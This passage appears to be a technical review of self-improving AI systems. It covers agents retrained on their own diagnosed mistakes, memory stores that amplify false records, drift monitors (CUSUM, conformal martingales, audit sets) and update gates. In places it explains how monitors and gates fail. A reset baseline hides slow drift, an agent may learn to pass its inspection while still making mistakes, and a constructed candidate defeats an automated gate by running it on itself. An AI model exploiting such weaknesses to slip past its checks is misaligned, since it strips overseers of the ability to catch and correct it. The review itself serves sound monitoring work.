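1. A screening model looks for evidence of a mistake in the conversation, the tool results, the state of the order and the company's policy. It isn't told which version of the agent was involved or what quality scores the conversation already has.
2. An analyst model ties each suspected mistake to specific evidence, and a separate reviewer challenges the analysis. Unresolved cases don't count as mistakes.
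3. An attribution step determines whether the fault lay with the agent, its instructions, a tool or the inspection itself. Only the agent's own mistakes are used for training.
4. Another model corrects the first wrong decision, using only facts that the agent had at the time, and a verifier checks the correction.

An external frontier model handles the inspection and attribution and writes the corrections. People repair faulty tools and instructions, and must approve each new version. Jiang and colleagues keep these judgments outside the agent because a model that diagnosed its own mistakes would tend to reinforce them.

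The agent acts as its own teacher. A frozen copy of the agent receives the diagnosis and the correction. The agent, which never receives the correction, writes a new reply at the point where it went wrong. Training then moves the agent's probabilities for each word of that reply towards the frozen copy's.

The first two columns of figures in the table come from 559 simulated cases. The last column compares the satisfaction of real customers served by each version with that of customers served by GPT-5.4 in the same period.

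| Version | Simulated cases passed | Cases with a confirmed mistake | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 points |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 points |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 points |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 points |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | |

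Confirmed mistakes fell by more than two-thirds, with nearly all of the drop in the first and last rounds. The share of cases passed barely changed. Satisfaction rose to about GPT-5.4's level, and chance could explain the small leads in the last two rounds.

The 2.0% figure probably overstates how good the final version is. The team trained four variants in the last round and released the one with the best overall score on these same cases, so the figure is subject to the optimizer's curse. The team also used the same inspection procedure to score the test and to find mistakes for training. Although the two sets of cases were separate, the agent could still have learned to pass the inspection despite making mistakes. Customer ratings don't have that problem, but there were few of them.

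The clearest evidence about stability comes from the last round, in which the team tried three ways of learning from the same set of about 280 corrections. Only the method with the frozen teacher kept the agent working. Training the model to copy the corrections word for word made it call tools without stopping. Training it to prefer each correction to the original mistake made it hand customers to a human straight away, so it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Its rate of confirmed mistakes was 1.9%, lower than the released version's, because these short conversations gave it few chances to make mistakes.

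Carefully checked data therefore don't make an update safe, since a few hundred good examples broke a working agent in a single round. Jiang and colleagues also credit the outside judgments with preventing collapse. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it because they never ran the loop without those judgments.

### Agents that read their own notes

An agent can also change its later behavior without retraining. Many agents save their conclusions in a memory store and retrieve some of them for later tasks. The store is a record of the world and doesn't predict what an action will do, so it isn't a simulator. But a wrong conclusion can feed back in a similar way if the agent retrieves it, repeats it and saves it again.

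Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured this loop using a single fact about an invented company. The store starts with ten records, some of which give the fact with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieves eight records at random, answers a question about the fact, and adds its answer to the store. It never deletes anything.

Let f be the share of false records among n, and let γ be the probability that the agent's next answer is false. On average, one step changes f by

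(γ − f)/(n + 1),

so the store gets worse when the agent writes falsehoods more often than they already occur in it.

This leads to a copying threshold above which the false share grows. If one record in ten is false, and the agent retrieves it 80% of the time and then copies it with probability c, the agent writes a false answer with probability 0.8c. That exceeds the current false share of 0.1 when c is above 1/8. In general, the threshold is 1/k when the agent retrieves k records at a time. In stores that started 10% false, the threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 39 of 40 runs with invented facts. It was also correct in 353 of 360 runs with real capital cities.

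The threshold does not predict the outcome when most records are false at the start. Runs that began with a store that was 90% false tended to end either mostly clean or mostly false. Of 220 such runs with five models, 39 ended with no more than about 31% false records, 173 with more than 51%, and 8 in between. In each of two runs with the same model, seven of the eight records the agent retrieved at the first step were false. The agent answered correctly in one run, and the store ended 7% false, but in the other it copied the falsehood, and the store ended 99% false.

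The runs split because the agent copies a falsehood more readily when more of the retrieved records contain it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agent with a program that gave false answers at a constant rate of 30%, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range. Accumulating records therefore protects less here than in the regression examples, where each new model learned from all the data at once. This agent sees only eight records at a time, so a few unlucky draws or answers near the start can determine the outcome.

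Early corrections help more than later ones, partly because the store is still small. Adding 15 true records to a store with 9 false records out of 10 reduces the false share to 9/25, or 36%. If the store has already grown to 145 records, 144 of them false, the same 15 corrections reduce it only to 144/160, or 90%. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a mostly false store when true records replaced 15 or 45 of the agent's 150 answers.

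| When the true records were added | 15 corrections | 45 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 7% |
| Evenly spaced | 33% | 20% |
| At the end | 40% | 47% |

Without corrections the figure was 47%, so 45 corrections at the end made no improvement by this measure. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs and is very uncertain. When the team ran 220 trials of each schedule, 79% of uncorrected stores ended mostly false. The three schedules still ranked in the same order, so the advantage of early correction is better supported.

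Chen and colleagues tested a filter that accepted a new record only if it agreed with the majority. In stores that were already mostly false, this made the problem worse because the filter rejected true answers and admitted false ones. The stores of all five models ended up about 99% false.

Most of these experiments used invented facts, which probably exaggerates the danger. When every retrieved record was false, the models always copied the falsehood about the invented company. They copied falsehoods about real capitals less often, 71% of the time for the capitals they had learned least well and 41% for those they had learned best.

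Whether retrieval is random matters even more. Many agents instead retrieve the records most similar to the question. When one such method replaced random retrieval, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% if the store started 10% false, but was 100% if it started 90% false. The method kept retrieving the same eight records, so the store had little chance to move away from its starting condition.

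The results also depend on the agent never deleting a record. In these experiments, even the worst store still contained at least one true record that the agent might retrieve, but a store that deletes or overwrites old records could lose all its true ones.

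## Detecting drift while the system is running

In the memory-store experiments, early corrections helped more than late ones. The same is probably true of simulators, because their mistakes can stay in the stored data. Operators therefore need to notice drift while the system is running. They can compare the simulator's predictions with new outcomes, a fixed reference or another model, though each comparison misses some kinds of error. They can also inspect the training data.

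### What healthy residuals look like

Suppose a simulator predicts that a pushed block will slide 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the block slides 11.5 centimetres, the prediction residual is 1.5 centimetres, or z = 1.5 in units of the stated standard deviation. If the simulator is right, successive values of z average zero, are unrelated to one another and have a mean square of 1. This gives three tests for a batch of n residuals:

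- Bias: the average of z should usually lie within 2/√n of zero. An average of 0.3 over 100 residuals is three standard errors away, so blocks are very likely sliding further than predicted.
- Autocorrelation: the correlation between each residual and the next should also lie within about 2/√n of zero. A positive correlation points to an error that lasts, such as the wrong friction for one part of the table.
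- Stated uncertainty: if the errors are normally distributed, the sum of z² follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. For 100 residuals it falls between 74 and 130 about 95% of the time. If the real errors are twice as large as the simulator states, it will be about 400.

When the simulator predicts several quantities at once, z² becomes rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and S is their covariance matrix according to the simulator. The chi-squared test would have detected the filter divergence in the earlier thermometer example. By the 100th cycle, the predicted squared residual was about 1, but the actual value was about 26.

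The autocorrelation test works only for predictions one step ahead. Two successive 15-step predictions share 14 steps, so their errors are correlated even if the simulator is perfect.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses a check that also works for predictions without a bell-shaped distribution. For each outcome, it calculates the probability the model had assigned to that value or anything lower. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model's uncertainty is right. They cluster near 0 and 1 if the model is overconfident, and near the middle if it is underconfident.

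*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses residuals to decide when a robot should retrain. The simulator predicts the next 15 steps, and the system later averages the prediction errors over all measured quantities. If this average, or a similar one for the reward, moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the system retrains both the simulator and the policy. When a model car was moved from a simulated track to a real one, the residual jumped at once, and the car drove steadily after about eight minutes of retraining.

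They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car began to spin in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged residual barely changed because only the prediction of how fast the car was turning had become much worse. If one of 20 quantities has five times its usual error and the rest are unchanged, the average rises by only a fifth. Testing each quantity separately avoids this problem, although more tests mean more false alarms.

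As the earlier machine with two unknown coefficients showed, no residual test can reveal an error about actions that the system never takes.

### CUSUM and the moving baseline

A statistical test designed to be run once gives too many false alarms when an operator repeats it. At the usual 5% significance level, a daily test on independent data is more likely than not to raise a false alarm within 14 days. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in monitors of language models that grade other models' answers. A common test, which compares a rolling window with a baseline after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

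The CUSUM chart, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence over time. Let z(t) be the average residual in round t, measured from a baseline in units of its normal standard deviation. Starting from S(0) = 0, the chart computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The allowance k stops small deviations from adding up, and operators often set it to half the shift they want to detect. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects shifts in the other direction.

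With k = 0.5 and h = 5, one such sum takes about 10 rounds on average to detect a sudden shift of one standard deviation. If nothing has changed, it runs for about 930 rounds on average before a false alarm. These figures assume independent, normally distributed residuals and a baseline that the operator knows exactly.

The chart can fail badly if the operator resets the baseline at every update. The table compares a sudden shift of 1 with a drift of 0.1 per round, without random noise.

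| Rounds | S, sudden shift, fixed baseline | S, drift, fixed baseline | S, drift, baseline reset each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.0 (alarm) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 15 | | 5.5 (alarm) | 0 |
| 50 | | | 0 |

With a reset in every round, the chart registers only a deviation of 0.1 each time, which is below the allowance. After 50 rounds the total drift is 5 standard deviations, five times the sudden shift that the same chart detects in 10 rounds. With noise, the chance of an alarm during those 50 rounds is roughly one in ten, and it would be about half that without any drift.

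Even a more sensitive chart, tuned to shifts of 0.1 with the same average time between false alarms, would need more than 200 rounds to detect the drift.

Retraining can unintentionally reset the baseline. Each new version fits the latest data, so its residuals average about zero again, even if the data have shifted. In the earlier house-price example, the website's error kept shrinking while its estimates pulled prices away from what the house was worth.

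*MOSS* (2026), a monitor for search and recommendation systems, checks for slow decline by comparing the average score over the last 7 days with the average over the last 30. It issues a warning if the 7-day average is lower by a full point. The midpoints of the two windows are 11.5 days apart, so a steady decline of less than about 0.09 points a day would never trigger this warning.

A fixed baseline can also be wrong from the start. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies language models whose reasoning gets worse as a conversation grows longer, beginning at the first turn, so any reference period already includes some of the decline. Alarm settings also may not carry over to other models. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

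### Tests that allow constant checking

Conformal martingales limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks. They don't require residuals to follow a bell curve. The basic method has three steps:

1. Rank the new residual's size among those of a reference set. The share that are at least as large, with ties broken at random, is its conformal p-value, p.
2. Bet on p. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet that pays 1.5 − p for every unit staked then returns 1 on average, so it makes no profit.
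3. Multiply the returns. If M(0) = 1, then M(t) = M(t−1) × (1.5 − p(t)).

After a harmful change, large residuals become common and p is often small. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies M by 1.45, so 13 of them in a row raise it above 100. A result called Ville's inequality states that, if nothing has changed,

P(M ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

An operator who waits for M to reach 100 before raising an alarm therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, even if the monitor runs forever. An e-process generalises this idea and can multiply any non-negative factors whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 when nothing has changed. The 1% limit still holds.

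In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary conformal martingales also raise alarms about harmless changes. For example, a sepsis model might start to be used on more young patients, whose risk is easy to predict. WATCH therefore runs two monitors. The first tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the second gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs, and raises an alarm only if the outcomes still look unusual after this reweighting.

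If both monitors respond, the inputs have probably moved too far from the reference data. If only the second responds, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. A simulator's inputs are states and actions, so the same comparison could help distinguish a policy that has moved into new situations from a world that has changed.

In tests on three datasets, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect a harmful change. An earlier method that tracks how often outcomes fall outside the predicted range took 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues also describe a version with a weaker guarantee, which sets a minimum for the average time before a false alarm, as a CUSUM chart does. With that minimum at 20,000 observations, this version needed 102 to 156 observations to detect the change.

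These guarantees depend on assumptions that an update loop can break. The basic method requires exchangeability, meaning that the data would be equally likely in any order. Successive video frames from one robot attempt are clearly not exchangeable, so a developer should use one score per attempt. The general theorem in *WATCH* also requires that the next case not depend on the order of earlier cases, although it can depend on which cases they were. Early versions of the paper omitted this condition, which Prinster and colleagues have since added. A system that retrains its policy after every round probably violates the condition, because the order of the data affects what the policy does next.

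Farran's monitor ranks each new observation against a reference set of all earlier ones. After a change, observations of the new kind accumulate in that set and gradually stop looking unusual, so the monitor must detect the change before that happens. It also misses errors that were present from the start, because it tests only whether prediction quality has changed.

The limit on false alarms also applies only until the operator restarts the monitor. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that limiting false alarms over the system's whole lifetime requires dividing the allowed false-alarm probability among the monitor's runs. With a total of 5%, for example, the first run could be allowed 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. If the operator instead restarts the monitor at each of 50 updates and allows 5% every time, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 92%.

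In *Who Drifted*, an e-process kept false alarms within its limit and detected every drift, as long as it had enough fixed test cases. A close relative of CUSUM also kept false alarms low but missed a subtle change in how leniently the judge graded.

### Audit sets and frozen simulators

Testing every version of the simulator on the same audit set makes small losses in accuracy between versions easier to detect. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 60 wrong. If the two versions were tested on separate sets of cases, that difference could easily be chance. With the same set, the developer can compare the versions case by case. If the new version fixed 5 cases and broke 15, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

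Developers should compare each version's results on the audit set with those of the first version as well as the previous one. Comparing only consecutive versions, like using a chart whose baseline moves, can hide a gradual decline because each of fifty small losses can look like noise.

Rare events, such as a slipping scoop, barely affect the average error, so they need extra recordings and a separate error rate. Actions the policy never takes also need deliberate recordings, because an audit set drawn from ordinary operation contains none of them.

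Audit sets also go out of date. If all the recordings were made before the gripper's pads wore smooth, a simulator that correctly learns about the worn pads will predict those recordings less accurately. The developer can keep the old recordings, add a new batch every few months and report the error on each batch separately. If error rises on the old batch and falls on the new one, this suggests that the simulator is learning a real change in the equipment or its surroundings. If error rises on both, the update is probably at fault.

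A frozen copy of an earlier simulator provides a fixed baseline for new recordings. But its residuals can also rise because the agent's behavior has changed, as the terminal experiment showed.

Frozen models can also check a robot's actions while it works. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that commit to a block of 50 actions before consulting the policy again. If an object slips from the gripper at step 15, the robot may continue until step 50 as if it were still holding the object. A separate frozen simulator predicts what the cameras should show over the next few steps, given the planned actions. A small network detects mismatches between the predictions and the observations that persist or grow. If the network's risk score crosses a threshold, the policy rewrites the remaining actions.

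Liu and colleagues set the threshold using successful attempts, so that the system should intervene unnecessarily in at most 5% of similar successful attempts. When they caused disturbances in simulated household tasks, CheckVLA detected 77.9% of them early enough to act. A version whose simulator didn't receive the robot's actions detected 48.6%, probably because it couldn't tell accidents from expected changes. Across the full benchmark, CheckVLA raised success to 36.1%, compared with 27.6% when the robot replanned at regular intervals with about the same number of policy calls.

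The policy's confidence was a poor substitute for the frozen simulator's risk score. In a quarter of the attempts, the policy's uncertainty was low but the risk score was high, and these attempts included 48% of all failures.

The 5% limit covers only the first intervention, and only in attempts like those used to set the threshold. It doesn't cover missed failures or the safety of the rewritten actions. An update to the policy changes the attempts, so the developer has to set the threshold again. All the evidence comes from simulation. The frozen simulator also has errors, and it will miss a failure if one of them makes it predict the images that the failure produces.

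### Checks without new outcomes

Sometimes an operator wants to know, before the robot acts, where the simulator is wrong. The simplest check is to measure how much several simulators disagree, but as an earlier section showed, their disagreement can severely understate errors and misses any mistake they all share.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, argue that such checks are least reliable where developers most need them, because a simulator's estimate of its own uncertainty has the same blind spots as its predictions. Their method adds two other models and uses them in a cycle:

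1. A generator trained on videos proposes several plausible future states. It doesn't need action labels, so it can learn from far more video than the simulator can.
2. An inverse model infers which action would lead from the current state to each proposed state. It uses only a few features, such as the position of the gripper and the object it touches.
3. The simulator predicts the result of each inferred action.
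4. The system compares each prediction with the proposed state. The robot then carries out the action with the largest mismatch, and the simulator and the inverse model both train on the real result.

The method relies on inverse prediction being easier than forward prediction. Liu and colleagues prove this for a linear model with normally distributed noise. Let d_s be the number of quantities in the state, d_a the number in the action, d_z the number that the inverse model needs, and n the number of training examples. Measured by its effect on the predicted state, the simulator's expected squared error exceeds the inverse model's by a factor of at least

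[(d_s + d_a)/(2d_z)] × (d_s/d_a) × [σ_s/(λσ_a)]² × (n − 2d_z − 1)/(n − d_s − d_a − 1).

Here σ_s is the randomness of the world, σ_a is the uncertainty that remains about the action, and λ is the largest factor by which an error in the action can grow when it passes into the state. If d_s = 100, d_a = 5, d_z = 10, n = 200 and the noise term equals 1, the factor is about 200. The advantage is largest in complex scenes with little data, as long as a few features are enough to identify the action.

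Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks in grid worlds and simulated robot environments. With it, the simulator needed about half as much data as with other ways of choosing what to try. Policies trained with the simulator performed over 22% better, up from over 18% in an earlier version of the work, *Self-Improving World Models via Asymmetric Forward-Inverse Consistency*. In the grid worlds, the method did about as well as an ideal one given the simulator's true errors in advance.

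These tests show that the mismatches are useful for choosing what to try next. They don't provide an alarm threshold, because the method only needs to rank errors, not measure their size.

The inverse model and the simulator can also agree with each other and both be wrong. Suppose a motor moves a block by 2u when the command is u, and both models have learned this. The motor then weakens and moves the block only by u. The inverse model still infers a command of 1 for a movement of 2, and the simulator still predicts a movement of 2 for a command of 1, so the mismatch stays at zero until the robot acts. More generally, checks that use no new outcomes can detect unfamiliar inputs, but not a change in how the world responds to familiar ones.

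### Looking for synthetic data

The safest way to track synthetic data is to label every simulated rollout when the system creates it. Detectors are useful for outside data of unknown origin.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, screen text before training by measuring three things: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a document is. Such models tend to disagree less about machine-written text. If f is the list of these measurements, and μ and Σ are their average and covariance in text known to be human, the score is

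s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

A high score means that the text differs from the human reference, taking into account how the three measurements normally vary together.

When Myakala and colleagues scored text from a model family, they removed related models from the panel of three. The score still ranked a machine-written document above a human-written one in 82% to 96% of pairs, though each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind. When the team mixed repetitive, hand-written templates into clean text, vocabulary alone tracked the share of contamination slightly better than the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.97 against 0.93.

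Repetitive human writing can cause false alarms. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. A threshold based on repeated samples from a separate clean set flagged 4% to 7% in all six domains tested. Most of this "human" text came from templates, so the rates on real documents may differ.

Myakala and colleagues haven't yet tested the score on text from several generations of retraining, which is the case that matters most for model collapse, or compared it with existing detectors. Removing too much suspicious text can also delete useful information. In one small test, removing the highest-scoring three-quarters of a dataset deleted some of the facts that the model was meant to learn.

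These measurements apply only to text, so a robot simulator would need different ones. Even a perfect detector of synthetic data would miss false information in genuine records, and it couldn't distinguish an accurate simulation from an inaccurate one.

### Monitoring when people act on the predictions

Residual tests can reject a correct model if its predictions change the outcomes. The first hospital score correctly described the risk without treatment, but treatment halved the complication rate, so a CUSUM chart of the score's residuals would soon raise an alarm.

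Monitoring only untreated patients can give a false sign of drift. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their average outcome can change just because doctors start to trust the score more. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) therefore compare untreated patients who have the same score. If doctors' decisions depend only on the score and other recorded information, these patients' outcomes show whether the score is still accurate. When doctors also use unrecorded information, the outcomes give a biased measure of accuracy, but changes over time remain detectable as long as the bias stays constant.

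The method has no untreated high-risk patients to monitor if doctors treat all of them. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, detecting the change took much longer than it did when doctors relied less on the score. Leaving a randomly chosen group untreated would supply the missing outcomes, but it could harm those patients, as an earlier section described.

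Retraining can also delay or prevent alarms. In the simulations, retraining after a large change delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations. After a small change, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs, because retraining often corrected the model first. A change may therefore have occurred even if there was no alarm. Feng and colleagues keep monitoring data separate from retraining data, because using the same outcomes for both would bias the test.

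In a test on records from a model that predicts nausea after surgery, the monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model stayed fixed. A version that kept retraining remained accurate.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared six CUSUM procedures for a model of hospital readmissions. Each procedure paired one of three definitions of accuracy with data from either ordinary or randomised care. Some give more weight to outcomes that treatment decisions make rare. For instance, if only one in ten high-risk patients goes without a follow-up appointment, each patient who goes without one counts ten times.

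A seventh, naive procedure ignored the effect of treatment. It detected the change fastest when risk changed for every patient, partly because treatment had already made the model look inaccurate, but it was among the slowest in other cases. The most sensitive method checked whether the predictions were overconfident for any group of patients. Randomised care sped up detection when the change affected patients who had follow-up appointments, but slowed it when the change affected those who didn't, because ordinary care already supplied more data on the latter group.

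### Outcomes that arrive late

A monitor that needs outcomes can't detect a failure until they arrive. Suppose a hospital discharges 10 patients a day, and a chart needs 50 outcomes to detect that its readmission model has failed. If outcomes were known immediately, the alarm would come after 5 days. If the hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether each patient returns, the alarm comes after 35 days, and the faulty model has scored 350 patients by then. If the hospital also updates the model every week, it will have released five new versions in that time, so it has to record which version made each prediction, or it may attribute the failure to the wrong one.

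Late outcomes can also mislead. Suppose 20% of patients return within 30 days, with returns spread evenly over that period. Six days after discharge, 4% have returned, and the hospital doesn't yet know whether the others will. The readmission rate appears to be 100% if the hospital counts only patients whose outcome is known, and 4% if it counts everyone else as a success. The hospital can avoid both mistakes by waiting the full 30 days for each group, or by comparing the group's six-day rate with those of earlier groups.

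An early measure like this gives faster warnings but misses changes that affect only later readmissions. Monitoring the inputs is even faster because it doesn't require outcomes. It can show that the hospital is seeing different patients, but not that similar patients now face a different risk.

### Which methods detect which errors

The table assumes that outcomes arrive promptly, except for the methods that don't need them.

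| Method | Sudden change in the world | Slow drift over many updates | Damage to predictions for situations that no longer arise | Old errors about actions never tried | Predictions that come true because people act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual tests, CUSUM or martingales with a fixed baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same tests with a baseline reset at each update | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No |
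| Audit set | Only with new cases | Yes | Yes, if the set includes them | Only with deliberate recordings | Yes, if the cases predate the system |
| Frozen simulator tested on new recordings | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disagreement between models | Only if inputs look unfamiliar | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes, but not shared mistakes | No |
| Forward-inverse consistency | Only if inputs look unfamiliar | Only if the models stop agreeing | Sometimes | Sometimes, but not shared mistakes | No |
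| Detector of synthetic data | No | Only one possible cause | No | No | No |
| Comparable untreated cases | Yes | Yes, with a fixed baseline | No | No | Yes |

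## Deciding which updates to accept, and what regulators require

A developer who notices drift will usually retrain the simulator, but the new version may be worse than the one it replaces. An update gate is a procedure for testing each new version before the system relies on it. A typical gate has five steps:

1. Train a candidate while the present simulator keeps running.
2. Compare the two on real held-out cases, with a separate limit for each kind of rare failure.
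3. Run the candidate in the background, where it predicts live outcomes but has no influence on actions.
4. Release it on a few machines or on low-risk tasks.
5. Extend the release, or go back to the old version.

When failures are rare, the comparison requires many attempts. To be 95% confident that a candidate misses fewer than 5% of scoop slips, a developer needs 59 recorded slips, and the candidate must predict all of them. If the scoop slips in 1% of attempts, recording 59 slips in ordinary operation would take about 5,900 attempts, so the developer will probably have to cause slips deliberately.

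A background run tests the candidate only on actions that the current system chooses. Like a hospital's silent trial, it can't show what happens once the candidate's predictions influence decisions. The release should start small because a planner may exploit an error in the candidate that the current policy never encounters.

Restoring the simulator's old weights does not fully undo a bad update. Recordings made under the bad version stay in the training data, and a policy trained in that version keeps the behaviour it learned there. Developers therefore need to save the simulator, policy and alarm settings together, and label every recording with the versions in use at the time.

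### Testing the simulator and the policy as a pair

Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Anything*, describe a gate for systems that update both a policy and a simulator. Before any retraining, the system assesses the present simulator on four criteria:

- Error: how far its predictions are from observed outcomes.
- Calibration: whether its stated probabilities match observed frequencies.
- Drift: whether its reliability is changing.
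- Coverage: whether the observed outcomes include the kinds of action that the policy now proposes.

The assessment uses only predictions from the simulator's current version, which can include new predictions for old cases. The verdict is "reliable", "unreliable" or "insufficient". The system retrains the simulator only if the verdict is "unreliable" and it has enough data and computing budget. Poor coverage leads to "insufficient", so a lack of contrary evidence doesn't count as reliability. But the gap in coverage may persist unless the system tries the untested actions.

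Each new component must then do at least as well as its predecessor on data set aside for the gate. The system combines the components that pass and compares the new pair with the old pair, because updates that are good separately can work badly together. Suppose a new simulator cuts the error on front grasps from 5% to 2% but raises it on side grasps from 10% to 20%, and a new policy increases the share of side grasps from 20% to 60%.

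| | Error with the old policy | Error with the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old simulator | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| New simulator | 5.6% | 12.8% |

The new simulator passes a test on the old policy's grasps, and the new policy may well succeed more often with the old simulator. But when used together, the new simulator and new policy more than double the prediction error. If a pair fails, the gate keeps both old components, even though one of the new ones might have been useful alone. The design also reserves a third dataset, the audit set, for final reporting.

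The experiments cover parts of this design. In one, a fixed language model proposed four corrections to a faulty program, and a simulator of test results helped choose which one to run. Over 600 attempts, the repaired program passed all hidden tests in 29.2% of cases with a fixed simulator and 31.2% with one that retrained on the results. A conventional verifier of similar capacity reached 26.3%. Cui and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.2 to 5.5 points for the fixed simulator's advantage over the verifier, but no interval for the further 2-point gain from retraining. If that estimate is about as noisy, chance could explain the gain.

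Another experiment shows why a gate needs more than one measure. An agent had to tick the right boxes on a web page and submit the form. An intermediate version raised success from 51% to 79% and used fewer actions, but episodes with a wrong submission rose from 9 to 21. A gate based only on success would have accepted it. The final version reached 99% success with one wrong-submission episode, although a comparison system reached 98% success.

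In laboratory planning, five successive policies scored 21.8%, 38.0%, 42.0%, 44.6% and 46.0% on the same 200 tasks, with each gain smaller than the last. These results don't show whether the gate helped, because Cui and colleagues report no comparison with a system that accepts every update. They also say that whether a policy and simulator can keep improving together still needs to be tested over several rounds on a single task.

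### A chain of improvements that makes things worse

Even a gate that makes no measurement errors can accept a long series of updates over which the system gets worse. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* for programs tested under a time limit. The gate's score counts only the tasks that a program gets right within the limit, while the true score counts all the tasks it eventually gets right.

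Suppose the first version of a program solves all six of its tasks, but finishes each one just after the time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but stops it from solving another.

| Version | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Gate's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
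| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 2k tasks, k updates raise the gate's score from 0 to k and halve the true score. Comparing each version with the original instead of its predecessor wouldn't prevent this, because every later version also beats the original under the time limit.

The proof assumes only that the limit is long enough for a program to read a task and answer it, and that the gate accepts any rise in its score. No program needs to deceive the gate. But while the theorem shows that such a chain exists, it gives no estimate of how often training would produce one. It also counts slow answers as fully correct. If a robot needs an answer within a second, an answer after two seconds may be worthless, in which case the original program was never good.

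A longer time limit exposes the decline because the slow programs wait only slightly longer than the original limit. Given enough time, the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3, so the gate would reject the first update. Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit for routine rounds and an occasional longer test. The same construction works for any limit fixed in advance, so a longer limit isn't a permanent fix. It is still unknown how quickly the true score can fall when updates adapt to the testing schedule.

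Similarly, a gate that tests a simulator only on two-second rollouts could keep accepting versions that predict better at two seconds but worse at 20 seconds. An occasional 20-second test would reveal the decline.

Moser and colleagues also prove that if candidates can be arbitrary programs, no automated gate can accept every real improvement, reject everything else and always reach a decision. They construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Time limits block this construction, because the candidate can't finish running the gate before its own time is up, but they don't prevent the chain of declining versions. The proof doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

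### What repeated testing costs

Real gates also make statistical errors, and these grow when a developer reuses one test set. Suppose the set contains 1,000 recordings of a block balanced on its edge, which falls left or right at random, so no simulator can predict more than 50% of new falls. If the developer tests 100 unrelated candidates and keeps the best, its test score will be about 54%. If the developer instead reverses the predictions of every candidate that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will score about 60%. An update loop can overfit in a similar way without anyone intending it, because each accepted version carries forward changes that happened to suit the test cases.

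Rationing the information that comes out of the test limits this. Suppose the developer learns only whether the gate accepted each candidate, and the test data influence training in no other way. Each candidate then depends on the earlier verdicts alone, so 50 rounds allow at most 2^50 − 1 different candidates. With N possible candidates, a test set of

n = ln(N/δ)/(2ε²)

cases is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's measured error rate is more than ε below its real one. The table uses δ = 5% and ε = 5 percentage points.

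| Testing policy | Real cases needed |
|---|---|
| One candidate, one test | 600 |
| One set for 50 rounds, retired early if it accepts three candidates | 2,600 |
| One set for all 50 rounds | 7,500 |
| A fresh set for each of 50 rounds | 69,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and a tolerance of one point would multiply them by 25. For comparison, the robot arm in the table-top loop made 250 real attempts per round. Reusing a test set takes far less data than collecting a new one each round, but the guarantee ends once someone studies the failed cases to improve the next candidate. A reused set also goes out of date, so a practical compromise is to keep one sealed set for deciding which updates to accept and check it against a small fresh batch each round.

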